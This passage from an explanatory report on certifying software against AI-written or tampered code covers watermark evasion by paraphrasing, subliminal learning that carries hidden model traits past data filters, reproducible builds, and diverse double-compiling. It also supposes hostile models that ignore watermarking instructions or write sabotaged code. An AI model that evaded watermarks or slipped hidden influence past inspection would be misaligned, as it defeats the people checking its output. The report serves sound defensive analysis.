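In an old project with little AI code, most of the detector's flags are wrong. In a new project, its flags are usually right, but about a quarter of the files it doesn't flag also contain AI code. If someone removed the comments, the detection rate would be about 21%, and the detector would miss nearly 800 of the 1,000 AI-involved files in the middle row.

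False alarms are more of a problem when a certificate covers a whole program, as it usually would. If each human-written file has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and errors in different files are independent, a program of 100 such files has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A certifier who rejected every program with a flagged file would therefore reject most human-written programs of that size, but tolerating a few flags would mean accepting some AI code.

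### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model puts into its output so that someone with the right key can recognise it later. Natural language leaves a lot of room for such patterns. Code leaves less, because a single wrong character can break a program, but programmers can freely choose many of the names in it.

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) uses the first letters of these names. A secret key selects "green" letters from those that most often begin names in human-written code. The system then instructs the model to prefer names and comments that start with green letters. If the code fails its tests or the pattern is too weak, the system has the model try again. This usually takes about two attempts in total.

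To detect the watermark, someone with the key counts the names that start with a green letter. In human-written code this happens a little more than half the time. Suppose the rate is 55% and the calculator's source has 20 names. An unmarked file would be expected to have 11 green ones. If it has 18, the chance of getting at least that many by luck is

P(X ≥ 18) = C(20,18)·0.55¹⁸·0.45² + C(20,19)·0.55¹⁹·0.45 + 0.55²⁰ ≈ 0.0009

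or about one in a thousand. Short programs are harder to mark because they have few names.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection ranged from 96.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of short Python exercises to 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on another. Removing comments from the marked code lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.946, and having another AI paraphrase the code, renaming variables where necessary, lowered it to 0.714. Programmers rename variables all the time, often with an AI's help, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a model didn't write the code, even if that model watermarks its output.

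Unlike Xu and colleagues' detector, a watermark can identify the model that wrote the code. If each model has its own key, a certifier can test the code against every key to see which one matches. If several models share a key, the test shows only that one of them wrote the code.

PromptMark depends on the model following an instruction, which a hostile model could ignore. Other methods add the pattern as the model's software selects each token, so they don't need the model's cooperation, but whoever runs the model has to turn them on. The certifier also needs a key for every model the programmer might have used, including models that anyone can download and run without a watermark. A watermark can therefore be evidence that a particular model wrote some code, but it can't rule out that another one did.

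### The model as a build tool

Some programmers now use an AI model much like a compiler. They write a description of what they want, have the model generate the code, and regenerate it when they change the description. Monperrus (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* by having a model generate a coding agent.

In the experiment, a language model first wrote a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent. Claude Code then received the specification with the request "implement the spec in a single python file" and produced a working agent without manual edits. Given the same specification and request, the new agent wrote a second working version of itself. Monperrus checked both versions against the specification by hand.

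A compiler reaches a similar milestone when it can translate its own source code. Monperrus concludes that programmers should maintain and review the specification and treat the code as disposable. An engineer can read 926 words in five minutes, but StrongDM, a software company, has published a specification of about 34,900 words on the same principle. Monperrus acknowledges that longer specifications are harder to check and may contradict themselves.

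A certifier who reviewed only the specification would leave a lot unchecked, because two programs can both meet it and still behave differently in cases it doesn't cover, as with the calculator's rounding rule. Monperrus recommends checking that the specification describes each action in the generated code, so somebody still has to read the code. The experiment also still depended on a language model. The new agent is a short program that sends its tasks to one, so a model wrote the second version too.

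Monperrus compares a model's weights, the numbers set in training, to a compiler's binary. Both are opaque, and a third party may update them. A tampered compiler can corrupt every program it builds even when all the source code is clean, and tampered weights could likewise affect every program the model generates. The same applies to the service programmers use to reach the model and to the computer the agent runs on.

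The comparison is weaker for checking the result. With a suitable compiler and a fixed environment, an independent party can rebuild the same source and expect the same binary. A model given the same specification twice will often write different code. The model calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference, such as another name for a function, changes the text on which all later choices depend. Fahad and colleagues ran each of their experiments twice for this reason.

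Always picking the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness from a model's output, but small differences in arithmetic can still change it. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A service that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order at different times. This rarely affects the output, but it can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. An agent's output may also change because it reads files or web pages that have changed since its last run.

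Monperrus therefore advises programmers to always use one fixed version of the model and to record the agent's full run in a controlled environment. If the weights are available for download, the certifier can record their hash and know exactly which model wrote the code. If the model later proves unsafe, someone can look up everything it produced, which was Corbet's reason for putting model names in the kernel's labels. Using the same weights, software, hardware and random choices may even reproduce the run exactly.

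When a company runs a model on its own computers, the version name is only the company's claim about what it ran. Even a verified hash doesn't show whether the model is trustworthy. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) write that weights "do not link back to the training data by default". Pinning the version prevents the model from changing between builds, but a pinned model can still be hostile.

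### Traits that pass from one model to another

The training data matters because one model may have learned from another. A company might bar an untrusted model from writing its code but still train its own model on the untrusted model's output. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that reading this output for anything suspicious may not be enough, because of an effect they called subliminal learning.

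In the experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal, and ask it to name its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 10,000 lists and asked 50 versions of the question 100 times each. Students often pick the teacher's animal far more than before training, although their training data never mentioned it.

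The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named cats 3% of the time. When they kept the weights fixed and trained only a very small add-on, a common way to save computing power, it named cats 87% of the time. This may be surprising, because developers often use such restrictions to keep training from changing a model too much.

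Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an accident of this add-on method, strongest at medium sizes and absent when training changed all the weights. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak at medium sizes to poorly chosen training settings. When they tuned the settings for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best, and with enough data, students whose weights were all trained also acquired it. Nief and colleagues also found that one student trained to prefer wolves named them in 97.9% of answers when the test began with the same general instruction as its training, but in only 13.0% without that instruction. The figure before training was 8.9%. A certifier who tested the student without the instruction could easily miss the trait.

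Cloud and colleagues believed that teacher and student had to share a base model, the version both started from, for a preference to pass between them. Certifiers would then have had a simple rule, which was to train only on output from unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose history they knew in detail. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did, and how much the probability typically rose in those students.

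| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker. Exceptions included a rise of 61 points between models that differed in both starting weights and data order. Most of the detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

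In a second set of experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from the text it produced. This method is increasingly common. Here a shared base model gave no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Abilities, like preferences, can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The student counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 percentage points above the base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

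*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) proposes an explanation for the difference. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a certain direction. A student that learns the same shift becomes slightly better at predicting the teacher's numbers and also picks up the preference. Much of the shift is specific to one model, so a model with different weights gains less from copying it.

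Filters also fail on ordinary text. In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. Fixed rules and an AI judge that knew what to look for then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, including some with a different base model. Later researchers found faint traces of it in the remaining text that people and AI judges could often identify, which may explain why it passed between unrelated models.

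None of these experiments tested whether a student model would write sabotaged code, but they show that a company can't rule out an untrusted model's influence by inspecting the training data that model generated. It is safer to exclude the model's output entirely, which requires knowing where all the data came from. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that when developers train a new model on another model's output, the first model's unknown sources become part of the new model's history.

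## Reproducible builds

Declarations, logs and detectors all concern source code, but most people install a binary that someone else built. A signed build record identifies the machine that built the binary, but the user still has to trust that machine. A reproducible build gives the same binary, bit for bit, whenever anyone builds the same source in the same declared environment. An outsider can therefore repeat the build and compare the results, and if they match, the user no longer has to trust the first machine. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, argue for requiring identical bits because a single bit can make the difference between a safe program and an insecure one.

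### Why two builds of the same source differ

Suppose the calculator's "About" window shows when the program was compiled. Two untampered builds made a minute apart then contain different text, so their hashes differ. Timestamps are the most common cause of such differences. In November 2023, Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented issues, of which 127 (30%) involved timestamps, 71 (17%) randomness, including random file order, and 68 (16%) file paths. Many timestamps come from tools that add the time by default, such as compression programs and PDF generators.

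The usual way to keep timestamps from differing between builds is to set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a fixed date, normally that of the last change to the source. Tools that support this setting write that date instead of reading the clock. If the build writes the date as text, it must also use a fixed time zone, or builds in Paris and Tokyo can still differ.

Two computers may list the contents of the same folder in different orders, so a program that packs files in the order listed can produce two different archives. Builds that run several jobs at once have a similar problem because the jobs don't always finish in the same order (*Kettle*, 2026). Sorting the files or job outputs first solves both problems, provided every computer sorts by the same rule. The rule has to be specified because alphabetical order can depend on a machine's language settings.

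Compilers often record the folder that held the source code, which helps programmers trace errors. If one programmer builds in a folder called "alice" and another in "bob", their binaries can differ because they contain those names. The widely used compiler GCC now has options for recording only the path within the project, or everyone can build in a folder with the same name.

Random values need more individual attention. The Reproducible Builds project's monthly report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) says that in February 2026 Jeremy Bicha noticed that a new version of GNOME Clocks no longer built reproducibly. The sound files differed in their serial numbers and checksums. Bicha fixed this by generating the sound files with another audio program. In other cases developers can give the random-number generator a fixed starting value, or use the tool strip-nondeterminism to remove known variable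 details from the finished files.

To find out why two builds differ, developers compare the results with diffoscope, which unpacks them and shows the differences in readable form. Drexel and colleagues still describe the work as manual and very time-consuming. Bitcoin and the Tor Browser, two early adopters, avoided some of it by building in a standard virtual machine, which gives everyone the same paths and settings. A virtual machine can't fix a build that generates random values, however.

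### From source to matching hashes

Debian's package repro-threshold is a convenient example because the program itself checks rebuilds. Debian lists the source files for version 0.1.0-1 as a 76,092-byte source archive, 4,728 bytes of packaging files and a short description file. The build turns these into the .deb file that users install. Debian's record of the upload, dated 21 January 2026, lists a .deb file of 2,465,224 bytes with a SHA-1 hash that begins with ed679b92.

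The build also produces a .buildinfo file, which contains the hashes of the .deb files and the exact version of every package installed in the build environment, including the compiler. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing such tools. Debian's developers designed .buildinfo files in 2014, and Levsen (2026) likens them to SBOMs in *reproduce.debian.net*.

A rebuilder is an independent party that repeats the build. Its server usually runs rebuilderd, a program that watches Debian's archive for new packages and fetches the .buildinfo file for each one. This file lists the versions of the compiler and other tools used in the original build. The server downloads those versions from Debian's dated archive, since many have been replaced by newer ones, and builds the source on a minimal Debian system with exactly these versions installed. It then compares the hash of its own .deb file with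 the hash of the published one. If the hashes match, the rebuilder publishes a signed attestation. If they differ, it records a failure, and someone has to find out whether the cause is harmless, such as a stray timestamp, or a sign of tampering.

Outsiders may be unable to check even a deterministic build without a file like .buildinfo, because they don't know which compiler to use. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports success rates from 25% to 80% in verifying samples from several package collections that, unlike Debian's, leave building to each project. Many failures occurred because projects hadn't fixed the versions of their build tools, or because their automated release systems changed the source before compiling it.

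The old tools also have to remain available. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, confirms reproducibility when it publishes an app. Reproducible Builds reports that Nanni and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those still matched the published versions. Missing dependencies caused about three-quarters of the failures. A certificate that relies on a rebuild therefore needs an archive of tools and dependencies that lasts as long as the certificate.

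### How many rebuilders have to agree

A user who relies on one rebuilder has only moved their trust from Debian's build servers to someone else's. Levsen, who presented reproduce.debian.net to Debian's developers in May 2026, asked whether they wanted to put all their trust in one person. A user can instead choose n rebuilders and accept a binary only if at least k of them report that their own builds match it.

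*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025) introduces a program that applies this rule. The user lists the rebuilders they trust and sets k, and the program blocks any package that fewer than k of them have confirmed. The check is part of installation, so it doesn't depend on a user or AI assistant remembering to do it. The AI assistants in Shan's experiment never verified a record.

Suppose a user trusts three rebuilders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any one of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker controls at least k of n is

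P = Σ C(n,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

For n = 3, k = 2 and p = 0.05, this gives 3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. Suppose also that each rebuilder has a 10% chance of being offline or failing to reproduce a sound package for a harmless reason.

| Confirmations required, out of 3 | Attacker can get a tampered binary accepted | User can't install a sound binary |
|---|---|---|
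| 1 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 27.1% |

A rule that requires k of n rebuilders to confirm a package tolerates k − 1 corrupt rebuilders, or n − k that fail to confirm a sound package. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise here.

The figures in the middle column depend heavily on the rebuilders being independent. If a single break-in would give the attacker all three, the risk is 5% whatever the value of k. Even a 1% chance that one flaw exposes all three raises the risk under the strictest rule from about 0.01% to just over 1%, and adding more rebuilders with the same flaw can't bring it below 1%.

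Independent confirmations are also hard to count. In *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (2026), kpcyrd gives an example of a user querying three addresses that belong to only two operators. If the user required confirmation from any two of the three addresses, one operator could supply both. There are also few operators to choose from. Levsen counted five or six instances of rebuilderd for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, all running the same software. A certifier would also have to check whether the same AI agent has access to several operators' servers.

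Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle to more rebuilders. Drexel and colleagues ran theirs on a refurbished desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, although building every official Arch package takes at least 32 GB.

### How much software is reproducible

When Debian's developers first rebuilt their packages on a large scale, in September 2013, 24% were reproducible. By January 2014, after fixes to a few common tools, 67% were, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Debian's policy has recommended reproducibility since 2017.

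In May 2026 the recommendation became a requirement for new packages. Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the software controlling entry to "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, would now block new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. That release, forky, is due in 2027, according to BornHack's *reproduce.debian.net*. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and Paul Gevers of the release team invited maintainers to request exceptions for problems they can't fix.

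*Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that, at the time, 23,371 of forky's architecture-independent packages had passed on reproduce.debian.net and 414 had failed, a success rate of about 98.3%. These packages contain files such as scripts and documentation, which are the same for every type of processor. For packages compiled for ordinary PCs, Levsen gives a rate of 97.2%.

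Security updates for Debian's current stable release did worse, at about 83%. Only 15 to 17 source packages accounted for the failures in each group, so the percentage could change quickly. But an election office with an otherwise frozen system would need to check security updates most.

Debian also runs a stress test, which builds each package twice and varies conditions such as the date and the build folder. In June 2026, 36,485 of forky's packages for PCs (95.4%) passed this test and 1,256 (3.3%) gave differing results, according to Reproducible Builds. Most of the rest didn't build. Gevers considers the easier test on reproduce.debian.net more important to users because it covers the binaries they install.

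Also in June, kpcyrd noticed that every package in the basic container for "sid", Debian's constantly changing development version, had been reproduced. A container is a ready-made system without a kernel, which developers use as a base for their own software. Arch Linux had reached the same milestone in 2024. A full desktop or server has many more packages, and in an example from Levsen's talk, 60 of the 2,268 on one computer were not reproducible.

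Drexel and colleagues report a figure of 75.8% for Arch Linux as a whole in November 2023. Their own rebuilder also revealed a previously unnoticed packaging mistake that affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that websites use to obtain encryption certificates.

NixOS, another version of Linux, builds every package from a recipe that fixes all its inputs. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) rebuilt 17 snapshots of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023. Between 99.68% and 99.95% of packages still built, but fewer produced identical binaries. According to Reproducible Builds, a later study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found that the share of packages with identical binaries peaked at 93% in 2024. Fixing the inputs therefore lets developers repeat a build years later, but they still have to remove timestamps and random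 values to make the binaries identical.

Outside these Linux distributions, the results are much poorer. Dietrich and colleagues found that when two automated tools rebuilt popular packages from PyPI, the main collection of Python software, 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds, respectively, were identical to the published files. Rules that discount harmless differences raised these figures to 60.2% and 78.9% for rebuilds from equivalent source, but a certifier would have to trust the rules. For Docker, a popular system for making containers, Solarin found that only 2.7% of the images that could be built were reproducible without extra configuration.

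*They don't care about this* (2026) looked at applications for secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer that can prove to outsiders which binary they are running. The proof is of limited use unless someone can connect the binary to its source code, yet 91.3% of the applications weren't reproducible. Even among those whose developers published a reference value, only 37% were reproducible.

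### Two attacks

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders altered the build of a network-management product. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes how the source repository stayed clean while the binary the company shipped contained a backdoor. A signed record from the affected build machine would have looked normal.

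If SolarWinds' product normally built reproducibly, anyone who compiled the repository's source on a clean machine could have detected the attack, because their binary would have differed from the one the company shipped. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) cites SolarWinds as a reason for Python's developers to support such checks. But SolarWinds' source code wasn't public, so only the company or someone it had given the code to could have done the comparison. Other suppliers have opened their code to selected inspectors, as Huawei did in Britain.

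In early 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression program found in most versions of Linux, released two versions with a backdoor that could have let its owner take over servers. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about three years earning the project's trust. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while investigating why logins were half a second slower than usual.

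Part of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, disguised as test data. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains that the file that activated it was only in the released source package, so people who read the repository couldn't see that file. Many Linux distributions compiled xz from the released package. Rebuilders would have started from the same package and got the same backdoored binary, so they would all have agreed, whatever the value of k.

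In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposed building xz twice, once from the released package and once from the repository. Since xz is reproducible, the two results should be identical unless the released package contains something that changes the binary. The results were identical for a normal version of xz.

Malka then tried the backdoored version on NixOS, and the results were again identical. The backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora and had stayed inactive on NixOS, so neither binary contained it. The two builds differed only after Malka changed a setting to activate it, with one library growing from 210 to 258 kilobytes. Malka acknowledges that NixOS wouldn't have discovered the backdoor without this change, and that the article's title is therefore "a little bit catchy". The same comparison on Debian or Fedora should have revealed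 the backdoor, because it was active there.

Comparing the released source directly with the repository is difficult because the two often differ for good reasons. Developers add ready-made manuals and set-up scripts to a release so that users don't have to generate them. The database project PostgreSQL has dealt with this by making its release package reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository. In March 2026 Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a service that checks the integrity and reproducibility of Debian's source packages, according to Giraud on Debian's news feed.

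None of these comparisons would help if a maintainer put all of the malicious code in the repository, because both builds would contain it. The project would then depend on a reviewer noticing it.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a binary came from a particular source and set of tools. Like a signed build record, it doesn't show whether an AI wrote that source, and someone still has to review the code.

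Muto and Suzaki, whose work the Reproducible Builds project summarised in June 2026, point out that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files a build reads, so that outsiders can check whether it used the intended tools. Ron and Monperrus instead run the compiler inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof along with the binary. The proof shows that the claimed compiler translated the claimed source, so nobody has to repeat the build. Neither method shows that the compiler itself is trustworthy.

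Drexel and colleagues warn that if all rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, they can all produce the same malicious binary. Debian's procedure requires every rebuilder to install the compiler version recorded in the .buildinfo file, so they all depend on the same compiler, and someone has to use a different one to test it.

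## Diverse double-compiling

Programmers usually build each new version of a compiler with an older one. If the older binary is corrupt, the new one can be corrupt too, even if nobody has tampered with the source code. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to test whether the first compiler's binary matches its source.

### The trusting-trust attack

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so it compiled its own source code. Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler's binary could therefore survive recompilation.

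Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, demonstrated the attack and made it famous in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His corrupted C compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a C compiler, it passed the corruption on to the new binary. Thompson could then remove all signs of the attack from the source code.

Suppose a corrupt compiler binary inserts a backdoor when it compiles the login program, and inserts its own malicious instructions when it compiles a new version of the compiler. A reviewer who reads the source code of both programs will find nothing wrong, because the malicious instructions exist only in the binaries. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source code doesn't remove them, because the corrupt binary does the compiling. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect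 you" from untrusted code.

Large compilers are too complex and change too often for the reviewer to read their binaries in practice. In his demonstration, Thompson also corrupted the tool that displays binaries in readable form to hide the attack.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) says that another group at Bell Labs used Thompson's compiler and never detected the attack. Wheeler later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The group noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time they recompiled it, which was due to a bug, and they experimented until the self-copying part broke. Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was. A certifier can't count on a future attacker making the same mistake.

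Criminals have also attacked development tools. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected copies of the Delphi compiler, and those copies then infected every program they built. In 2015 a counterfeit version of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps, according to an estimate by the security company FireEye.

### How the test works

Henry Spencer proposed the idea behind DDC in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler developed it into a full method, with a proof and experiments, and used the following notation:

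- c_A is the compiler binary under test, and s_A is the source code it supposedly came from.
- c_P is the "parent", the compiler that supposedly built c_A, and s_P is the parent's source code.
- c_T is the trusted compiler, which the tester brings in from elsewhere.

The tester first compiles the parent's source code with the trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the source code of the compiler under test:

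stage1 = compile(s_P, c_T)

stage2 = compile(s_A, stage1)

Finally, the tester checks whether stage2 and c_A are identical, bit for bit.

Suppose the calculator's programmer uses version 5 of a C compiler, whose makers say they built it with version 4. A certifier tests version 5 with a C compiler from an unrelated company. The table shows made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, for two cases. In the first, version 4 was clean. In the second, it was corrupt and passed the corruption on to version 5.

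| Binary | Source code | Compiler used | Hash if version 4 was clean | Hash if version 4 was corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 (c_P) | s_P | An earlier version | e83f | b160 |
| Published version 5 (c_A) | s_A | Version 4 | 7c1e | d904 |
| Ordinary rebuild of version 5 | s_A | Version 4 | 7c1e | d904 |
| stage1 | s_P | Trusted compiler (c_T) | 52ab | 52ab |
| stage2 | s_A | stage1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |

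In the clean case, stage2 has the same hash as the published version 5, so the compiler passes. In the corrupt case, stage2's hash is still 7c1e but the published binary's is d904, so the compiler fails. The ordinary rebuild matches the published binary in both cases, so a reproducible build alone can't detect this attack.

Different compilers almost never produce the same binary from the same source code, and DDC doesn't need them to, though Wheeler's readers often assume it does. In the table, version 4 and stage1 come from the same source code but have different hashes (e83f and 52ab) because different compilers built them. DDC compares the binaries that version 4 and stage1 produce when each compiles s_A, not version 4 and stage1 themselves.

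If two companies' compilers translate the calculator's source code, the two binaries will contain different machine instructions, but both should show 4 when the user enters 2 + 2. Version 4 and stage1 are also two translations of one program, so their outputs should match too. That program is a compiler, so its output is a binary instead of a sum.

This works only if the source code fully determines the output. Wheeler gives the example of a short C program that reads a whole number and adds one. It must print 6 when given 5, whichever compiler built it, but its result for 2,147,483,648 may vary between compilers because the C standard guarantees only a much smaller range for that type of number. The parent's source code must not depend on such compiler-specific behavior when it compiles s_A.

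Even a certifier who trusts c_T has reasons not to use it for everything. c_T may be slow, expensive or made for another type of processor, and DDC needs it to handle only one program, s_P. Relying on c_T entirely would also recreate the original problem, since anyone who corrupted it would control every later binary. With DDC, an attacker has to corrupt both c_A and c_T to escape detection.

### What the proof assumes

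Wheeler wrote three formal proofs with an automated theorem prover and checked them with a separate program. The first shows that if stage2 and c_A are identical, then c_A corresponds exactly to s_A, meaning that it does what the source code specifies and nothing else. The second shows that stage2 and c_A will be identical if nobody has tampered with anything. The third supports one assumption of the second, for cases where a known "grandparent" compiler built the parent. Wheeler counts five, nine and three assumptions in the three proofs. Some are shared, so there are twelve in all:

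| Assumption | Proofs that use it |
|---|---|
| stage1 is what c_T produces from s_P | 1, 2 |
| stage2 is what stage1 produces from s_A | 1, 2 |
| c_T translates s_P accurately | 1, 2 |
| A binary corresponds exactly to its source code if a compiler translated that code accurately | 1, 2, 3 |
| s_P, accurately translated, gives a compiler that translates s_A accurately | 1 |
| c_A is what c_P produces from s_A | 2 |
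| c_P corresponds exactly to s_P | 2 |
| Compiling means running a compiler on source code set up for the target machine, and keeping only the resulting program | 2 |
| s_P is portable and deterministic when it compiles s_A | 2 |
| Binaries that correspond to the same portable, deterministic source code give the same output for the same input | 2 |
| c_P is what the grandparent compiler produces from s_P | 3 |
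| The grandparent compiler translates s_P accurately | 3 |

In the first proof, stage1 is a faithful version of the parent compiler because c_T translates s_P accurately. A faithful version of the parent translates s_A accurately, so stage2 corresponds exactly to s_A. If c_A is bit-for-bit identical to stage2, it must also correspond to s_A.

If an assumption used only in the second proof is false, stage2 and c_A will probably differ. The mismatch may reflect a real attack, as in the hash example, where the corrupt version 4 didn't correspond to its source code. It may also be a false alarm, since a compiler that orders its output at random can fail the test without any tampering. The mismatch doesn't show which assumption was false, so the tester has to look for the cause. A false assumption in the first proof is more serious, because stage2 and c_A could then match even though both are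 corrupt. The first proof also requires a sound comparison, so the certifier has to trust the program that compares the files and the way the files were obtained.

The trusted compiler c_T may have bugs, or even be malicious, as long as it translates s_P correctly. Similarly, the machine that runs the test needs to behave correctly only during the test.

### What a match leaves to the reviewer

If c_A passes, reviewers can trust that its source code matches the binary people actually use, but they still have to read the source code to check for unwanted behavior. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting telemetry calls, which collect usage data, into the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that DDC wouldn't normally detect such behavior, since the binary may be doing exactly what its source code specifies.

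The reviewers need to read the parent's source code, s_P, as well as s_A. If s_P contained instructions to corrupt s_A, an accurate translation of s_P would carry them out, and c_A and stage2 could contain the same corruption. For a compiler built from its own source code, s_P and s_A are the same text, so one review is enough.

A match also covers only one binary. Malicious code might be in version 6's source and absent from version 7's, but survive in version 7's binary because version 6 compiled version 7. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the test for every release, or at least at unpredictable times.

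The test covers whatever the tester counts as the compiler. This can include the assembler and linker (the programs that finish a compiler's work) or even a whole operating system, if the source code is available. Wheeler thinks DDC could in principle extend to chips, though it is much harder to establish that two chips are identical.

### Tests on four compilers

Wheeler first tested TinyCC, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. Nobody had tampered with TinyCC, but stage2 and c_A didn't match. After a long search, Wheeler found two harmless causes. One was a bug in TinyCC that made it choose a longer form of some instructions when it compiled itself. The other involved a number type that uses 10 bytes but is stored in 12. TinyCC never set the two spare bytes, so their contents could vary. With both problems fixed, the binaries were identical.

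The researcher Wolfgang Goerigk had written the next two compilers for a dialect of Lisp. One was sound and the other carried out a trusting-trust attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the sound source code, so the corrupt one would have passed a common self-test for compilers. DDC gave a match for the sound binary and a mismatch for the corrupt one. When Wheeler compared the corrupt binary with stage2, the differences showed special treatment of a login program, which no sound compiler would need.

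The fourth was GCC's own C compiler, with a compiler from Intel as c_T. Wheeler and a colleague had first tried to test the GCC binary in Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, but Fedora's developers hadn't recorded enough information to recreate it. Wheeler therefore built a new binary from source code. He used GCC 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several more recent versions.

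Again the binaries did not match at first. GCC's binary included the name of the folder where Wheeler had built it, so both builds had to use the same folder. GCC's build process was also supposed to recompile everything in its second stage, but it copied one support library from the first, so the resulting binary contained code from two compilers. Once Wheeler had corrected this, the binaries were identical.

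The GCC test shows that DDC works on a large industrial compiler. It provides little evidence about the GCC binaries other people were using at the time, because Wheeler tested one he had built himself. The test also did not cover the assembler, linker or operating system. The missing build information should be less of an obstacle now for distributions such as Debian, whose .buildinfo files record the tools used to build each package.

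### GNU Mes

Besides these experiments, Wheeler knows of one real use of DDC on a public compiler. It was applied to GNU Mes, a small program used as a starting point for building whole systems from source code. Reproducible Builds (2019) announced that developers of three Linux distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, had built Mes at a meeting in Marrakesh. Each distribution used a different major version of GCC for the first stage, and all three produced the same Mes binary, bit for bit. Later work produced the same binary with TinyCC.

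*GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (Cascadian, 2020) quotes an email in which Wheeler was sure that this counted as DDC. But Wheeler thinks it increases confidence only to a limited extent. The three distributions all used GCC and shared other components, such as the Linux kernel and the standard C library, though in different versions. A corruption that had been in GCC for many years could have affected all three builds. The TinyCC result helps with this, but Wheeler found the published details "sketchy".

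DDC hasn't become routine since then. In 2023 Vagrant Cascadian, who works on reproducible builds, wrote in *GNU Mes 0.25 released* about looking forward "with a long view" to a way of building systems that includes DDC.

### How independent the compilers have to be

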